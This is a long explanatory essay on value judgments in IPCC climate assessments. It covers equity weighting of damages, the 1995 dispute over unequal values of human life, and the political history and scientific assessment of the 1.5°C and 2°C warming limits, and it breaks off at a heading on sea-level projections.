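Climate impacts that look modest in a worldwide total can be intolerable to the people who suffer them. Suppose the rising sea destroys the whole economy of an island nation of 100,000 people with an average income of $4,000. In a world of 8 billion people with an average income of $12,000, the loss is about 0.0004% of world income. No published estimate of global damage is precise enough to show a loss that small, but the islanders have lost everything they had, including their country.

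Small island states have argued for as long as the treaty has existed that warming is dangerous if it ends a country, however small. According to the IPCC's *Cross-Chapter Boxes and Cross-Working Group Boxes* (2022), their alliance proposed insurance and compensation for climate damage during the treaty negotiations in 1991. They later campaigned for a 1.5°C limit, and many now tell the UN in their national climate plans that sea-level rise threatens their existence.

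Many people live in poor farming regions, but they earn so little that their losses hardly affect a total measured in dollars. In 1995, the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* for Working Group III put the damage from 2–3°C of warming at one to a few per cent of national income in countries with diversified industrial economies. For countries that depended on farming or forestry, the few available estimates were several times larger.

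The reasons for concern include both views, with one column for the distribution of impacts and another for global aggregate impacts. In the 2022 diagram, the distribution column first changes colour at about half a degree less warming than the aggregate column, so a reader who saw only the aggregate column would conclude that the world could warm by 1°C without detectable harm. The distribution column has one set of colours for the whole world, so it can't show an islander what will happen to a particular island, but it does remind governments to ask who is harmed. In 2007, the IPCC likewise listed the spread of impacts across regions, sectors and population groups among the things that inform a judgment of danger.

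### Weighting losses by income

Economists can also put some concern for the poor into the total itself, by counting a dollar of loss for more when it falls on a poorer person. This is equity weighting. The usual formula is

weight = (mean income ÷ the person's income)^η

where η, the Greek letter eta, expresses how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer.

Suppose two populations of equal size earn $40,000 and $2,000 per person, and climate change costs the richer one 1% of its income and the poorer one 10%. The losses are $400 and $200 per person. The combined loss is 1.4% of total income, and the richer population bears two-thirds of that loss.

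With η at 1 and a mean income of $21,000, each dollar the richer population loses counts as 21,000 ÷ 40,000 = 0.525 dollars, and each dollar the poorer one loses counts as 21,000 ÷ 2,000 = 10.5 dollars. The weighted loss is 0.525 × $400 + 10.5 × $200 = $2,310, or 5.5% of total income. This is the simple average of 1% and 10%, because losing a given share of one's income counts equally for everyone when η is 1.

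| η | Weight on a richer person's dollar | Weight on a poorer person's dollar | Weighted loss, as a share of total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 3.2 | 2.2% |
| 1 | 0.525 | 10.5 | 5.5% |
| 2 | 0.28 | 110 | 53% |

The physical damage is the same in every row. The last figure means that someone who chooses η = 2 cares far more about the poorer population's $200 than about anything that happens to the richer one, not that half the world's income disappears.

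Research cannot fully settle which row is right. In *Social, Economic, and Ethical Concepts and Methods*, a chapter of the Fifth Assessment Report, Kolstad, Urama and colleagues (2014) suggest a thought experiment for finding one's own η. Half of a country's people consume twice as much as the other half. The government can give each poorer person one unit of consumption, but only by taking more than one unit from each richer person, because taxes are wasteful. Someone who would accept taking up to two units from each richer person has an η of 1. A limit of four units implies an η of 2, and eight implies 3. According to *Equity weighting increases the social cost of carbon*, economists typically use values between 1 and 2.

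Part of the answer is empirical, since an extra $100 presumably does more for someone who is hungry than for someone choosing a better hotel. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total wellbeing, would give a poor person's dollar more weight for that reason alone. A prioritarian also holds that a given gain in wellbeing matters more when it goes to someone badly off. Both beliefs raise η, and its value alone does not show how much comes from each.

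Choosing η = 0 is also a value judgment, even though it sets every weight to 1 and so removes the weights from the calculation. It assumes that a dollar matters equally whoever loses it. By that standard, a policy that takes $200 from someone on $2,000 and gives $201 to someone on $40,000 makes the world better, although the first person loses a tenth of their income and the second gains about half a per cent. Some people may accept that, but they need to argue for it, just as someone who chooses η = 2 does.

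The usual argument is that analysts should measure the total first and leave governments to redistribute the proceeds. In 1995 the IPCC accepted this separation only if institutions that could redistribute the costs of climate change existed or governments could create them. Kolstad and colleagues object that no tax authority operates above the national level, and that even the best tax system would leave some inequality because redistributive taxes have costs. Without such transfers, the poorer population in the example loses its $200.

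Adding up today's losses without weights is also inconsistent with how many economists compare generations. They already use η there. They expect people in the future to be richer, so they count a dollar of future loss for less. In the standard formula, the discount rate is δ + ηg, where δ is any extra preference for the present and g is the growth rate of consumption. With no such preference and 2% growth, η = 2 gives a discount rate of 4%. An economist who uses that rate but leaves today's losses unweighted assumes that a dollar matters less to rich people in 2100 than to us, but just as much to rich people today as to poor ones. Applying η consistently does not always strengthen the case for cutting emissions, because a higher η puts more weight on poor countries' losses but less on everyone's losses in a richer future.

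Equity weighting adds little to the imaginary island's loss because it adjusts for the islanders' low incomes but not for their small number. With η = 1, the loss rises from 0.0004% of world income to 0.00125%, which is the island's share of world population.

### The price of a life in 1995

A dispute over unequal values for human lives threatened to delay the Second Assessment Report. Working Group III's chapter on the social costs of climate change needed a money value for the deaths that warming would cause. Economists usually estimate this from what people will pay for safety. If someone would pay $100 to lower her risk of dying on the road by 1 in 10,000, the "value of a statistical life" is $100 × 10,000, or $1 million. A poorer person cannot pay as much, so the same method produces a lower figure.

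*Global row over value of human life* (Pearce, 1995) reported that the chapter's values for a human life ranged from $1.5 million in the richest countries to $100,000 in poorer ones. *One Western life is worth 15 in the Third World* (Lean, 1995) gave the values in pounds, as £940,000 in Europe and North America, £180,000 in the former Soviet Union and £62,500 in developing countries. The chapter's best estimate was that a doubling of carbon dioxide would do damage worth 1.5–2% of the world economy. Some estimates of the cost of cutting emissions were higher, so critics feared that the low values would give governments an excuse to do nothing.

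India objected first. Before a climate conference in Berlin that April, its environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to his counterparts around the world that the calculations were "absurd and discriminatory". In Britain, Crispin Tickell, an environmental adviser to the prime minister, called them "ludicrous". Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a London pressure group, accused the IPCC of seeming to endorse "the economics of genocide". He also objected that the economists had assumed people in poor countries would stay poor, whereas the IPCC, in other work on future emissions, assumed that they would grow richer and so would pay more for safety.

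Governments met in Geneva in late July to approve the summary, but delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and elsewhere rejected it and asked for a common value of life, preferably the higher one. Down To Earth, an Indian magazine, also lists Peru among the objectors and names Rajendra Pachauri, who later chaired the IPCC, as one of the economists whose work the delegates attacked.

David Pearce of University College London, who led the chapter, refused to revise it and called the row "a matter of scientific correctness versus political correctness". Times Higher Education reported his defence that the chapter only recorded how people value risks, and that income affects this. He told Fred Pearce that a common value might be legitimate but was not what the IPCC had asked for, that averaging the values would hardly change the conclusions, and that there was no scientific basis for using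 the higher figure everywhere. He denied that the chapter was a case for inaction, and had often called for action himself.

Some invented numbers show how both sides could be right about the arithmetic. Suppose warming kills 10 people in rich countries and 90 in poor ones:

| Value of a life | Total | Poor countries' share |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million in rich countries, $100,000 in poor ones | $24 million | 38% |
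| $240,000 everywhere, the average across the deaths | $24 million | 90% |
| $1.5 million everywhere | $150 million | 90% |

Averaging the monetary values assigned to lives in rich and poor countries doesn't change the total harm, as David Pearce said, but it completely changes who appears to suffer. Using the higher, rich-country value for everyone multiplies the total by more than six, and Pearce's critics wanted governments to see that larger total.

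He was also right that no experiment can show that every life is worth $1.5 million, but no experiment can show that the unequal values should be added up either. It is a fact that an Indian farmer would pay less than an American lawyer to avoid a given risk of death. But treating the farmer's death as a smaller part of the world's loss assumes that a dollar is worth the same to both of them, which is the judgment behind η = 0. Lean quotes the chapter's drafts as saying that the calculations "reflect discrimination against the less well off", which seems to half concede the point.

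The critics also overreached in places. Lean contrasted the official figure with estimates that damage could reach a quarter of the world's wealth each year, but those estimates were higher partly because they valued lives equally and partly because they included other kinds of damage that the chapter had left out.

Governments approved a new summary in Montreal in October. Its discussion of damages begins by calling the literature "controversial" and acknowledging that there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries. It then says that using a global average value could leave total damage unchanged while markedly raising the developing world's share, and that using the value typical of developed countries would increase the total several times. Times Higher Education had reported that, according to the revised summary, the authors would have reached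 the opposite conclusion if they had valued all lives equally, but the approved text does not say this.

The chapter's own estimate, a few per cent of world output, remained in the summary, accompanied by warnings. When a Welsh MP asked that December whether Britain would oppose material that used unequal values, a minister replied that the summary already contained reservations about them (Hansard, 1995).

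The approved summary was better than either side's original position because it showed readers how the answer depended on an ethical assumption. The economists had treated that assumption as part of the method, and the objecting governments wanted to replace it with one of their own. The episode also shows that political review can do more than remove inconvenient science. The governments' objections exposed a value judgment that, according to Times Higher Education, had passed both scientific and governmental review of the chapter.

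The next assessment moved towards valuing lives equally. The IPCC's *The Use of Average Damages* (2001) noted that many analysts considered unequal values unacceptable for a policy that all countries must decide together. It described the alternative of using one average value, around $1 million, for every life. This amounts to equity weighting with η = 1 if people's willingness to pay rises in proportion to their income. In 2001 the IPCC wrote only that this approach "may be a way" to reflect the equal value of lives, but by 2007 it said it had "recommended" the approach.

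### Welfare, rights and justice in the 2014 report

The IPCC brought in philosophers for the Fifth Assessment Report. It held an expert meeting on economics, costing methods and ethics in Lima in June 2011, and the moral philosopher John Broome became a lead author on the chapter by Kolstad and colleagues.

The chapter divides ethics into value and justice. Value concerns how good or bad an outcome is, including how well people's lives go. Justice concerns what people are entitled to. If a rich country compensates a poor one for damage caused by the rich country's emissions, the reason is justice, and the poor country may have a right to the money. If the rich country pays for a solar plant in the poor one because this will do a lot of good, the reason is value, and the poor country may have no right to complain if the money never comes.

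Economists' methods can handle value reasonably well, at least for human wellbeing, and they can handle distributive justice through weights. Kolstad and colleagues criticize analysts who leave the weights out, citing the 1995 dispute. By their account, omitting the weights made an American life worth perhaps 20 times as much as an Indian one. That gap is wider than the factor of 15 in the newspapers, which compared groups of countries. They also cite a study of air pollution in Delhi, where adding up unweighted dollars favoured projects in New Delhi, the richer area, while counting the people helped favoured projects in the poorer part of the city.

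But these methods are poorly suited to rights. The chapter's example is a Pacific island being submerged by rising seas. A cost-benefit analysis might find that saving the island would cost the world far more than the island is worth, and Kolstad and colleagues allow that this calculation might be correct. The islanders may still have a right not to lose their homes because of emissions from rich countries far away. If they do, that right may override the calculation, and the emitters may have a duty to protect them or at least compensate them.

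Even with equity weighting, enough small gains for other people can outweigh the destruction of a country, whereas a right is supposed to prevent that tradeoff. The chapter quotes the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that adding up everyone's gains and losses fails to take seriously "the distinction between persons", because a benefit to one person does not compensate somebody else for a loss.

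One difficulty with relying on rights is that some philosophers doubt that people who do not yet exist can have any. Climate policies also affect who meets whom and when they have children, so many people born into a warmer world would never have existed under a different policy, and it is hard to say that the emissions made them worse off. Kolstad and colleagues call this the "non-identity problem" and report that many philosophers think they can overcome it. This problem does not arise for islanders who are already alive. A harder problem for policy is that rights can conflict. If any serious harm to a small group makes warming unacceptable, then serious harm to a small group from rapid emission cuts, such as a poor community losing affordable fuel, ought to count in the same way, and a government would have to compare the two harms after all.

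The chapter's stated aim is to give policymakers the tools to answer ethical questions, not to answer them. It departs somewhat from this aim in one of its main findings, that distributional weights "may be advisable" in cost-benefit analysis, with medium confidence. It is unclear what medium confidence in an ethical claim means. More data could raise confidence in a claim about rainfall, whereas confidence here presumably reflects how far philosophers and economists agree. Governments are free to reject that consensus in a way that they are not free to reject a measurement. Even so, the chapter shows that danger can be a value judgment and still be open to argument, because someone who ignores the weights can be mistaken, or at least hold inconsistent views.

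### Can anyone calculate the global total?

All of this assumes that economists can estimate the unweighted damage. In 2014, the IPCC put annual losses from about 2°C of additional warming at 0.2–2.0% of income, but warned that the estimates were incomplete and that losses were more likely to be above this range than below it.

In 2022 Working Group II declined to do the same. Ward (2022), in a commentary for the London School of Economics, reproduces the approved paragraph. Its main conclusion, held with high confidence, is that the estimates vary too widely, and their methods are too hard to compare, for anyone to identify a "robust range". Governments and authors agreed that damage generally grows faster than temperature, that it would be lower at 1.5°C than at 3°C or more, and that people in developing countries often lose a larger share of their income. They had only low confidence that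 global damage could be higher than earlier estimates suggested.

Ward calls the 2022 paragraph a belated admission that the models are "simply not fit for purpose", a harsher judgment than the IPCC's. He also says the report avoids any quantification. The summary gives no global total, but the chapter behind it plots the individual estimates by method in *Figure Cross-Working Group Box ECONOMIC.1*. Statistical studies infer the effect of climate from past data on weather and output, structural models simulate how an economy would respond, and meta-analyses combine other people's estimates. The statistical studies may measure the effects of a hot year rather than a hotter climate, and they have to extrapolate to temperatures that no modern economy has experienced. An average of all the estimates would have had little meaning because the methods differ so much.

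Working Group III still used the estimates. The IPCC's *Cross-Working Group Box 1, Figure 1* shows the economic benefit in 2100, calculated from five studies, of keeping warming to a lower level, for example below 2°C instead of at 3°C. The working group needed the benefit in dollars because the cost of cutting emissions is also in dollars, and a government cannot compare that cost with a column shaded red on a risk chart.

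The best argument for aggregates is that governments have limited money, and a dollar spent on cutting emissions cannot also pay for vaccines. A list of separate harms can show that warming is bad for somebody at every temperature, but some people would also lose from any attempt to stop it. Without a common measure, it is hard to tell a sensible sacrifice from a wasteful one. Governments that refuse to state how they trade one harm against another will still make those trades when they set their budgets. The IPCC acknowledged in 1995 that cost-benefit methods had many imperfections, but still considered them a valuable framework for deciding how much to cut emissions, when and how.

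But the total leaves out whatever economists cannot price. The 1995 summary warned that warming might obliterate entire cultures and that no indicator existed for the economic value of losing them. Kolstad and colleagues add that numbers tend to draw attention away from considerations that are harder to measure. A total also becomes more contentious as more depends on it, most clearly in the case of the "social cost of carbon", the money value of the damage from one extra tonne of emissions, which US agencies have used as a benchmark for judging the costs of regulations.

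The choice of η has a large effect on this figure. Guidelines from 2023 allowed US agencies to weight costs and benefits by income, provided that they weighted both. *Equity Weighting Increases the Social Cost of Carbon* finds that this had even larger implications for the figure than the guidelines' lower discount rate, which had received most of the public attention. *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), published by the research and advocacy group Equitable Growth, argues that weights remove a bias against people on low incomes. Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters (2026) reviewed 515 studies of the social cost of carbon and show that the result depends crucially on how a study treats risk, time, inequality and lost lives.

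Immediately after his second inauguration in January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop considering the social cost of carbon. *How Should We Value the Future?* (Kemp and Van Doren, 2025) describes setting this figure as a matter of ethics as much as of science and economics. Dropping the figure is also an ethical choice, because an agency that counts the cost of a regulation but not the climate damage the regulation prevents has in effect valued that damage at zero.

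Governments could also choose a limit first and use economics only to find the cheapest way of meeting it. The IPCC reports that some researchers recommend this because they doubt the damage estimates. This approach makes the value judgment easier to see, since governments have to defend the limit itself, but it gives them less help in choosing one.

The IPCC's next assessment will include both approaches. Under the outline governments agreed in 2025, it will bring together global economic and non-economic losses. Every regional chapter, including one on small islands, is to cover how harm is distributed and what this means for human rights and justice.

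## How did the IPCC assess a 1.5°C limit that governments had chosen?

For its first quarter-century, the IPCC supplied evidence that governments could use to choose a limit on warming. But at the 2015 Paris climate conference, governments first agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, and then asked the IPCC what 1.5°C would mean. Scientists had helped produce both numbers, but governments decided through bargaining which numbers went into the treaty.

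### How 2°C became the limit

The economist William Nordhaus suggested in the 1970s that warming of more than 2°C would take the world beyond anything a human civilization had experienced. Forster adds in *1.5°C* that by 1990 scientists thought the risk of extensive and unpredictable damage would start to rise rapidly at 2°C. Experts also discussed a 1°C limit around that time, but politicians took up the 2°C figure.

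In 1995 the German government's advisory council on global change used reasoning much like Nordhaus's. It took the warmest global average of the periods between recent ice ages, about 16.1°C, and allowed another half a degree, which gave a limit roughly 2°C above the pre-industrial level. The past temperatures were an empirical estimate, but the decisions to stay near the range of past climates and to allow an extra half-degree were judgments about how much risk to take.

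The European Union's environment ministers adopted a 2°C limit on warming at a meeting on 25–26 June 1996. According to DeSmog (2022), a climate news site, this was the first time the number appeared in politics, and Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, was among those who agreed to it. The ministers also said that carbon dioxide concentrations "lower than 550 ppm" (parts per million) should guide efforts to cut emissions.

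The two numbers did not fit together well. For carbon dioxide alone, the standard approximation is

eventual warming = S × log₂(concentration ÷ 280)

where 280 ppm is the pre-industrial concentration and S is the warming that each doubling eventually causes. The IPCC's best estimate of S at the time was 2.5°C, which gives 2.4°C of warming at 550 ppm. Stopping at 2°C would have required about 490 ppm, and less once other greenhouse gases were counted. The ministers had asked for something below 550 ppm, so they did not strictly contradict themselves, but a government that aimed just under 550 ppm would probably have missed 2°C.

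EU heads of government confirmed the 2°C limit in 2005 and 2007. Other countries were slower. In Climática's *1.5 and 2°C*, Forster said international policy focused on a carbon dioxide limit until the early 2000s. The breakthrough came in July 2009, when the leaders of the major economies recognized a "scientific view" that warming should not exceed 2°C. The Copenhagen Accord repeated the phrase that December. No IPCC report had expressed such a view, and the panel's rule against recommendations would have prevented it, so the leaders were presenting their own value judgment as a scientific one.

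A small group of leaders had drafted the accord, and several countries refused to accept it, so the Copenhagen conference only took note of it. A year later, in Cancún, the convention's members formally adopted the 2°C limit. They also promised to review whether it was strict enough and to consider a 1.5°C limit.

### The small islands' campaign

The promise of a review was a concession to small island states and their allies. By the Copenhagen conference, more than 100 countries had supported a limit of 1.5°C or lower, and the islands campaigned under the slogan "1.5 to stay alive". They had evidence about coral reefs and rising seas, but their main argument was that other countries had no right to accept the loss of island nations. *A history of the 1.5°C target* (Cointe and Guillemot, 2023) traces the number to political pressure within the UN negotiations. *1.5 Degrees Was Never the End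 of the World*, an article in *The Atlantic* about the study, calls the target a "moral statement" and says it "isn't based on any scientific calculation".

Nobody had calculated a threshold at 1.5°C, but researchers already expected severe damage to reefs at around that level of warming. They could not show that 1.5°C was a natural place to set the limit, because damage had begun below it and would continue above it.

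For the review, the convention held a "structured expert dialogue" between 2013 and 2015, in which more than 70 experts, many of them IPCC authors, answered negotiators' questions in person. *Climate Science for Policy?* (Livingston 2018) includes a study of how the participants drew the boundaries of expertise. The dialogue's facilitators concluded that it was inadequate to treat 2°C as a guardrail below which warming is safe. They preferred to call it a defence line and recommended pushing it as low as possible, although they thought the science on 1.5°C was less robust.

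The first conclusion follows fairly directly from the evidence, since less than 1°C of warming was already harming people and ecosystems. The recommendation also depends on a precautionary judgment. Someone more worried about the cost of cutting emissions could have accepted the same evidence and waited for better research on 1.5°C.

In Paris, the island states got the 1.5°C limit into the agreement, but only as a goal to pursue, while countries that preferred 2°C kept it as the firmer commitment. The conference also agreed, as the United States wanted, that the treaty's article on loss and damage gives no basis for liability or compensation. The emission pledges that governments brought to Paris were consistent with about 3°C of warming by 2100, so they had agreed on the limit but not on the cuts needed to meet it.

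### The invitation to the IPCC

The Paris conference invited the IPCC to produce a special report in 2018 on the impacts of 1.5°C of warming and the related emission pathways. There was little research to assess. In 2014 Working Group III had found only a limited number of studies with scenarios that were more likely than not to keep warming to 1.5°C in 2100. Most research on impacts compared warming levels that were much further apart, such as 2°C and 4°C, and it was unclear whether climate models could distinguish the effects of half a degree from natural year-to-year variation.

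Some researchers also doubted that the limit was attainable. Readers might take a report full of pathways to 1.5°C as a sign that governments could still meet the limit comfortably, but dismissing it would mean telling island states that their main demand was hopeless. Cointe and Guillemot call the target "unreachable" and ask how it became the reference point for climate action.

The IPCC accepted the invitation in April 2016. Refusing would have been hard, because nearly the same governments belong to the IPCC and the UN climate convention. But the panel widened the subject. The report's full title puts 1.5°C in the context of sustainable development and efforts to eradicate poverty, which allowed authors to consider whether rapid emission cuts might themselves hurt poor people.

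### What the authors found in 2018

Governments approved the summary in Incheon, South Korea, in October 2018. The world had then warmed by about 1°C, and the authors expected it to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 at the current rate. They found clear differences between the two limits:

| Impact | At 1.5°C | At 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Decline of warm-water coral reefs | 70–90% | More than 99% |
| Plant species losing over half their climatic range | 8% | 16% |
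| Vertebrate species losing over half their climatic range | 4% | 8% |
| Arctic summers without sea ice | About one a century | At least one a decade |
| Warming of the hottest days in the mid-latitudes | About 3°C | About 4°C |
| Sea-level rise by 2100, from 1986–2005 | 0.26–0.77 m | About 0.1 m more |
| Fall in the yearly marine fish catch, in one model | 1.5 million tonnes | Over 3 million tonnes |

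The extra 10 centimetres of sea level rise would expose up to 10 million more people to its risks. Holding warming to 1.5°C could also mean that up to several hundred million fewer people are both exposed to climate risks and susceptible to poverty by 2050.

Net carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach zero around 2050 to keep warming at or close to 1.5°C. For 2°C, they would have to fall by about 25% by 2030 and reach zero around 2070. The IPCC also estimated that, from the start of 2018, people could emit about 420 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have a two-in-three chance of staying within 1.5°C. At 42 billion tonnes a year, they would use up this carbon budget in ten years.

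Only nine of the 90 pathways classed as compatible with 1.5°C stayed below that limit throughout the century. The other 81 overshot it and relied on removing carbon dioxide from the air to bring the temperature back down. The overshoot was less than about 0.1°C in 44 of them and larger in 37. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *62nd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-62)* (2025) reports the summary's conclusion that meeting the limit was still possible but would require "unprecedented" transitions in all aspects of society.

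### Why a comparison does not settle what is dangerous

The IPCC could answer this question much more easily than the one in Article 2, because governments had supplied the two levels of warming. It only had to estimate what happens at each level and report the difference, without deciding whether either was acceptable.

The answer therefore can't show that 1.5°C is safe. Most of the world's coral is still lost at 1.5°C. Someone who finds the loss of most reefs intolerable will consider both limits dangerous, someone who wants a remnant to survive will accept only the lower one, and someone who cares little about reefs may accept either. If governments had asked about 1°C and 1.5°C instead, the IPCC would no doubt have found 1°C better, because almost any such comparison favours the lower number, at least on impacts.

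Whether the lower limit is worth pursuing depends on its cost. The IPCC found that avoiding the last tonne of emissions would cost roughly three to four times more for 1.5°C than for 2°C, but it did not assess the total cost to the economy because too few studies existed. Governments could therefore learn from the report what they would gain from the lower limit and how fast they would have to cut emissions, but not how much it would cost in total.

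Comparisons involve some judgment too, since authors choose which impacts to list. The 2018 authors also judged levels of risk when they redrew the burning embers diagram, but a reader can use the table of impacts without accepting those judgments.

### Did politicians set the agenda for researchers?

Soon after the Paris Agreement, the geographer Mike Hulme and others questioned whether a political target should direct climate research in this way. *Taking science by surprise* (Livingston and Rummukainen, 2020) uses the 1.5°C report to examine how the IPCC organizes research, a role that had received less attention than its influence on policy. The IPCC doesn't commission research, but once it announces that it will assess a subject by a fixed date, researchers have a strong reason to publish on it before then.

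Climate modellers set up a project called HAPPI to simulate how 1.5°C of warming would differ from 2°C. Other teams produced new emission scenarios for the lower limit, raising the number from a handful in 2014 to 90 by 2018. So many scientists probably wouldn't have turned to 1.5°C at that moment if the islands had lost the argument in Paris.

The usual defence is that experts can legitimately answer a client's question. Suppose a town asks an engineer to compare a three-metre flood wall with a four-metre one. She can estimate how often the river would top each wall and what each would cost, and nobody would accuse her of choosing the town's level of risk. She would be at fault only if she distorted the figures to suit the council or failed to mention a flood that neither wall could stop.

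The IPCC handled this fairly well. It told governments that emissions would have to fall by nearly half in 12 years to meet the limit, which few of them can have wanted to hear. Cointe and Guillemot say that the IPCC "endorsed" the target by producing the report. That seems too strong, because the IPCC did not recommend 1.5°C, although its work certainly gave the target more standing. Critics also argue, separately, that the modelled pathways contained a hidden prescription.

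*Making policy-relevant knowledge in the IPCC Special Report on 1.5 degrees* (Livingston and Rummukainen, 2023) analysed reviewers' comments on the summary by three standards: whether knowledge is relevant to its users, whether the process is fair, and whether the science is sound. A request from governments guarantees relevance but does not make the science sound, and a tight deadline with a thin literature may make sound science harder to achieve.

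The charge is more convincing when aimed at climate research as a whole. Marbaix and colleagues suspect that the money and time spent on the difference between 1.5°C and 2°C came at the expense of studies of greater warming. Governments' pledges in 2018 still pointed to about 3°C, so researchers were learning more about a future that looked unlikely than about the one governments were heading for. It was legitimate to answer the question governments had asked, but somebody also needed to fund research on the ones they hadn't.

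Cointe and Guillemot call the relationship between climate science and politics a "codependency." Negotiators needed scientists to explain what their 1.5°C limit meant, and scientists became more relevant by explaining it.

### Noting or welcoming the report

At the climate conference in Katowice, Poland, in December 2018, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report they had requested three years earlier. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait were willing only to "note" it. Countries decide by consensus under the convention, so the four could block the wording, and the first week's talks on the report ended without a conclusion.

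The American delegation explained that welcoming the report would imply endorsing its findings. This objection has some merit, since a government can accept that scientists have done their job properly without adopting a 1.5°C limit. But the IPCC, to which all four countries belong, had approved the summary by consensus two months earlier, and the word "welcome" would not have committed anyone to a particular emission cut. The islands took the refusal to use it as an attempt by large oil producers to suppress the evidence.

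In the end, the conference welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited countries to use it, which let every delegation claim that it had not given way. The four governments did not change any of the report's findings, but they prevented the conference from welcoming them.

### The court's opinion

The report had more influence later. In Glasgow in 2021, governments recognized the 2018 report's main finding, that the impacts of climate change would be much lower at 1.5°C than at 2°C, and resolved to pursue efforts to stay within the lower limit. They repeated this in Dubai in 2023.

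These decisions mattered in court. After a campaign led by Vanuatu, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires of states on climate change. In its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, the court held that 1.5°C has become the "primary temperature goal" that countries agreed under the Paris Agreement. This went significantly beyond the treaty's wording. The MIT Climate Portal, for example, describes 2°C as the agreement's upper limit and 1.5°C as a more desirable goal.

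The judges relied on what governments had agreed since Paris and treated IPCC reports as the best available science. They did not find that 1.5°C is where danger begins. The opinion is not binding, but a government that plans for 2°C will now find it harder to argue that it is doing what it promised.

IPCC scientists had briefed the judges before the hearings. At the panel's February 2025 session in Hangzhou, Saudi Arabia complained about how the IPCC had chosen its representatives, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, replied that the briefing had covered only "purely scientific" information on the physics of climate change. By his account, the scientists left the legal meaning of the limit to the court.

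By then, warming was very close to the limit. The World Meteorological Organization put average warming in 2024 at about 1.55°C, the highest on record. One year above 1.5°C does not breach the Paris goal, which refers to a long-term average, and researchers estimated that people caused closer to 1.4°C of that year's warming. But by December 2026, people had used almost nine-tenths of the carbon budget that the IPCC calculated in 2018. Unless emissions fall extraordinarily fast, warming will pass 1.5°C, and meeting the limit will require bringing temperatures back down.

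### Who took "overshoot" out of the next assessment?

This makes it surprising that governments removed the word "overshoot" from the outline of the next Working Group II report. The word appears five times in the January 2025 draft, the IPCC's *Chapter Outlines of the Working Group Contribution* (2025). Two of these uses are in Chapter 2, where authors are to assess key risks, and reversible and irreversible impacts, under scenarios "including overshoot". The version that governments agreed in Hangzhou on 1 March refers instead to "different levels of global warming".

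The two phrases are not equivalent. Suppose one world warms to 1.5°C and stays there, while another reaches 1.8°C in 2060 and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. The second may have permanently lost species and ice by then. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Beyond the Limits* (2022), a campaigning response to the previous Working Group II report, stresses the finding that even a temporary rise above 1.5°C would cause further irreversible harm. Authors who report only on levels of warming could miss the effects of how the world reached them.

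No public account names a government that asked for the deletion. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin records that the Netherlands, Timor-Leste, Belgium, Luxembourg, Antigua and Barbuda, the United Kingdom and Chad "lamented" the deletion on the Thursday of the session. The IPCC's own draft minutes (IPCC, 2025) are unlikely to help, because the secretariat typically lists the countries that spoke on an item and then summarizes their views without saying who held which.

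The origin of the replacement wording is clearer. On the Tuesday, Antigua and Barbuda, supported by the United Kingdom, suggested that authors consider different levels of warming throughout the report. Malawi also wanted explicit references to such levels, including 1.5°C. Antigua and Barbuda and the United Kingdom then joined the complaint about losing "overshoot", so they evidently wanted both phrases. The Working Group's co-chairs presented a revised outline on the Wednesday, and they and their colleagues probably made the change in that revision or the next. That day, India and Saudi Arabia protested that nobody had explained how the revisions were made.

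India is the most plausible source of pressure, though the evidence is indirect. In the parallel talks on the Working Group I outline, it objected to what it saw as an overemphasis on overshoot. In the Working Group II talks, it wanted several references to mitigation removed because it considered them outside the group's scope, and overshoot pathways are largely about mitigation. Saudi Arabia opposed a proposal from Luxembourg, Switzerland and Italy to treat concepts such as overshoot consistently across the three working groups. The United States can't have asked for the change in the room, because it stayed away from the session, the first IPCC session it had missed.

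There may also have been an innocent reason. Norway, which supported strong language elsewhere, warned that some readers might take "overshoot" to mean a permanent breach of the limit, and asked for the term to be clarified.

Published accounts of these talks do not always agree. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that India questioned the focus on stabilizing temperature in one Working Group I chapter. Bose (2025), in *IPCC Approves Working Group Report Outlines*, written for Third World Network, says India asked why the same chapter did not refer to stabilization. Bose's article on the other two outlines, *IPCC* (2025), covers the main disputes in Working Group II and does not mention overshoot. It quotes Saudi Arabia objecting, in the talks on mitigation, to the "idea of 1.5°C alignment" and insisting that delegates were not there "to send political signals".

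*IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China* (Keating, McSweeney and Tandon, 2025) quotes Skea as saying that the talks on the outlines "had some of the quality of an approval session". The meeting ran more than 30 hours late, and many delegates from small islands and the poorest countries had to leave before the end, so the countries that had fought hardest for 1.5°C were poorly represented when the panel took its final decisions.

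The deletion may not matter much in practice. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Delays and Disagreements* describes the outlines as "indicative rather than prescriptive", and a co-chair of Working Group II assured delegates that the outlines would guide authors without influencing findings. Chapter 2 still covers irreversible risks under a range of climate scenarios, and its authors can include scenarios in which temperature peaks and falls. Working Group I kept "overshoot pathways" in the title of its Chapter 9. But Working Group II authors who want to cover overshoot will have to justify including it, whereas the draft would have required it.

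Governments have also disagreed about when the reports should appear. Many want them in time for the Paris Agreement's next review of progress, in 2028. India, Saudi Arabia and others want more time for research and review, partly so that scientists from developing countries can contribute. When the panel met again in Lima in October 2025, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that both sides still held firmly to their positions.

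## Have the assessments understated catastrophic outcomes?

In February 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18–59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out most of the additional rise that could occur if the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets began to flow into the ocean faster, although losing them could eventually raise the sea by several metres. People who think the IPCC is too cautious have cited this case ever since.

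Critics make three different claims, any of which could be true without the others. Some say the IPCC's central estimates are too low. Others accept the estimates but say the summaries leave out tail risks, meaning extreme outcomes that are unlikely or whose likelihood is unknown. A third group says scientists have studied extreme outcomes too little for the IPCC to assess them.

### The 2007 sea-level projection

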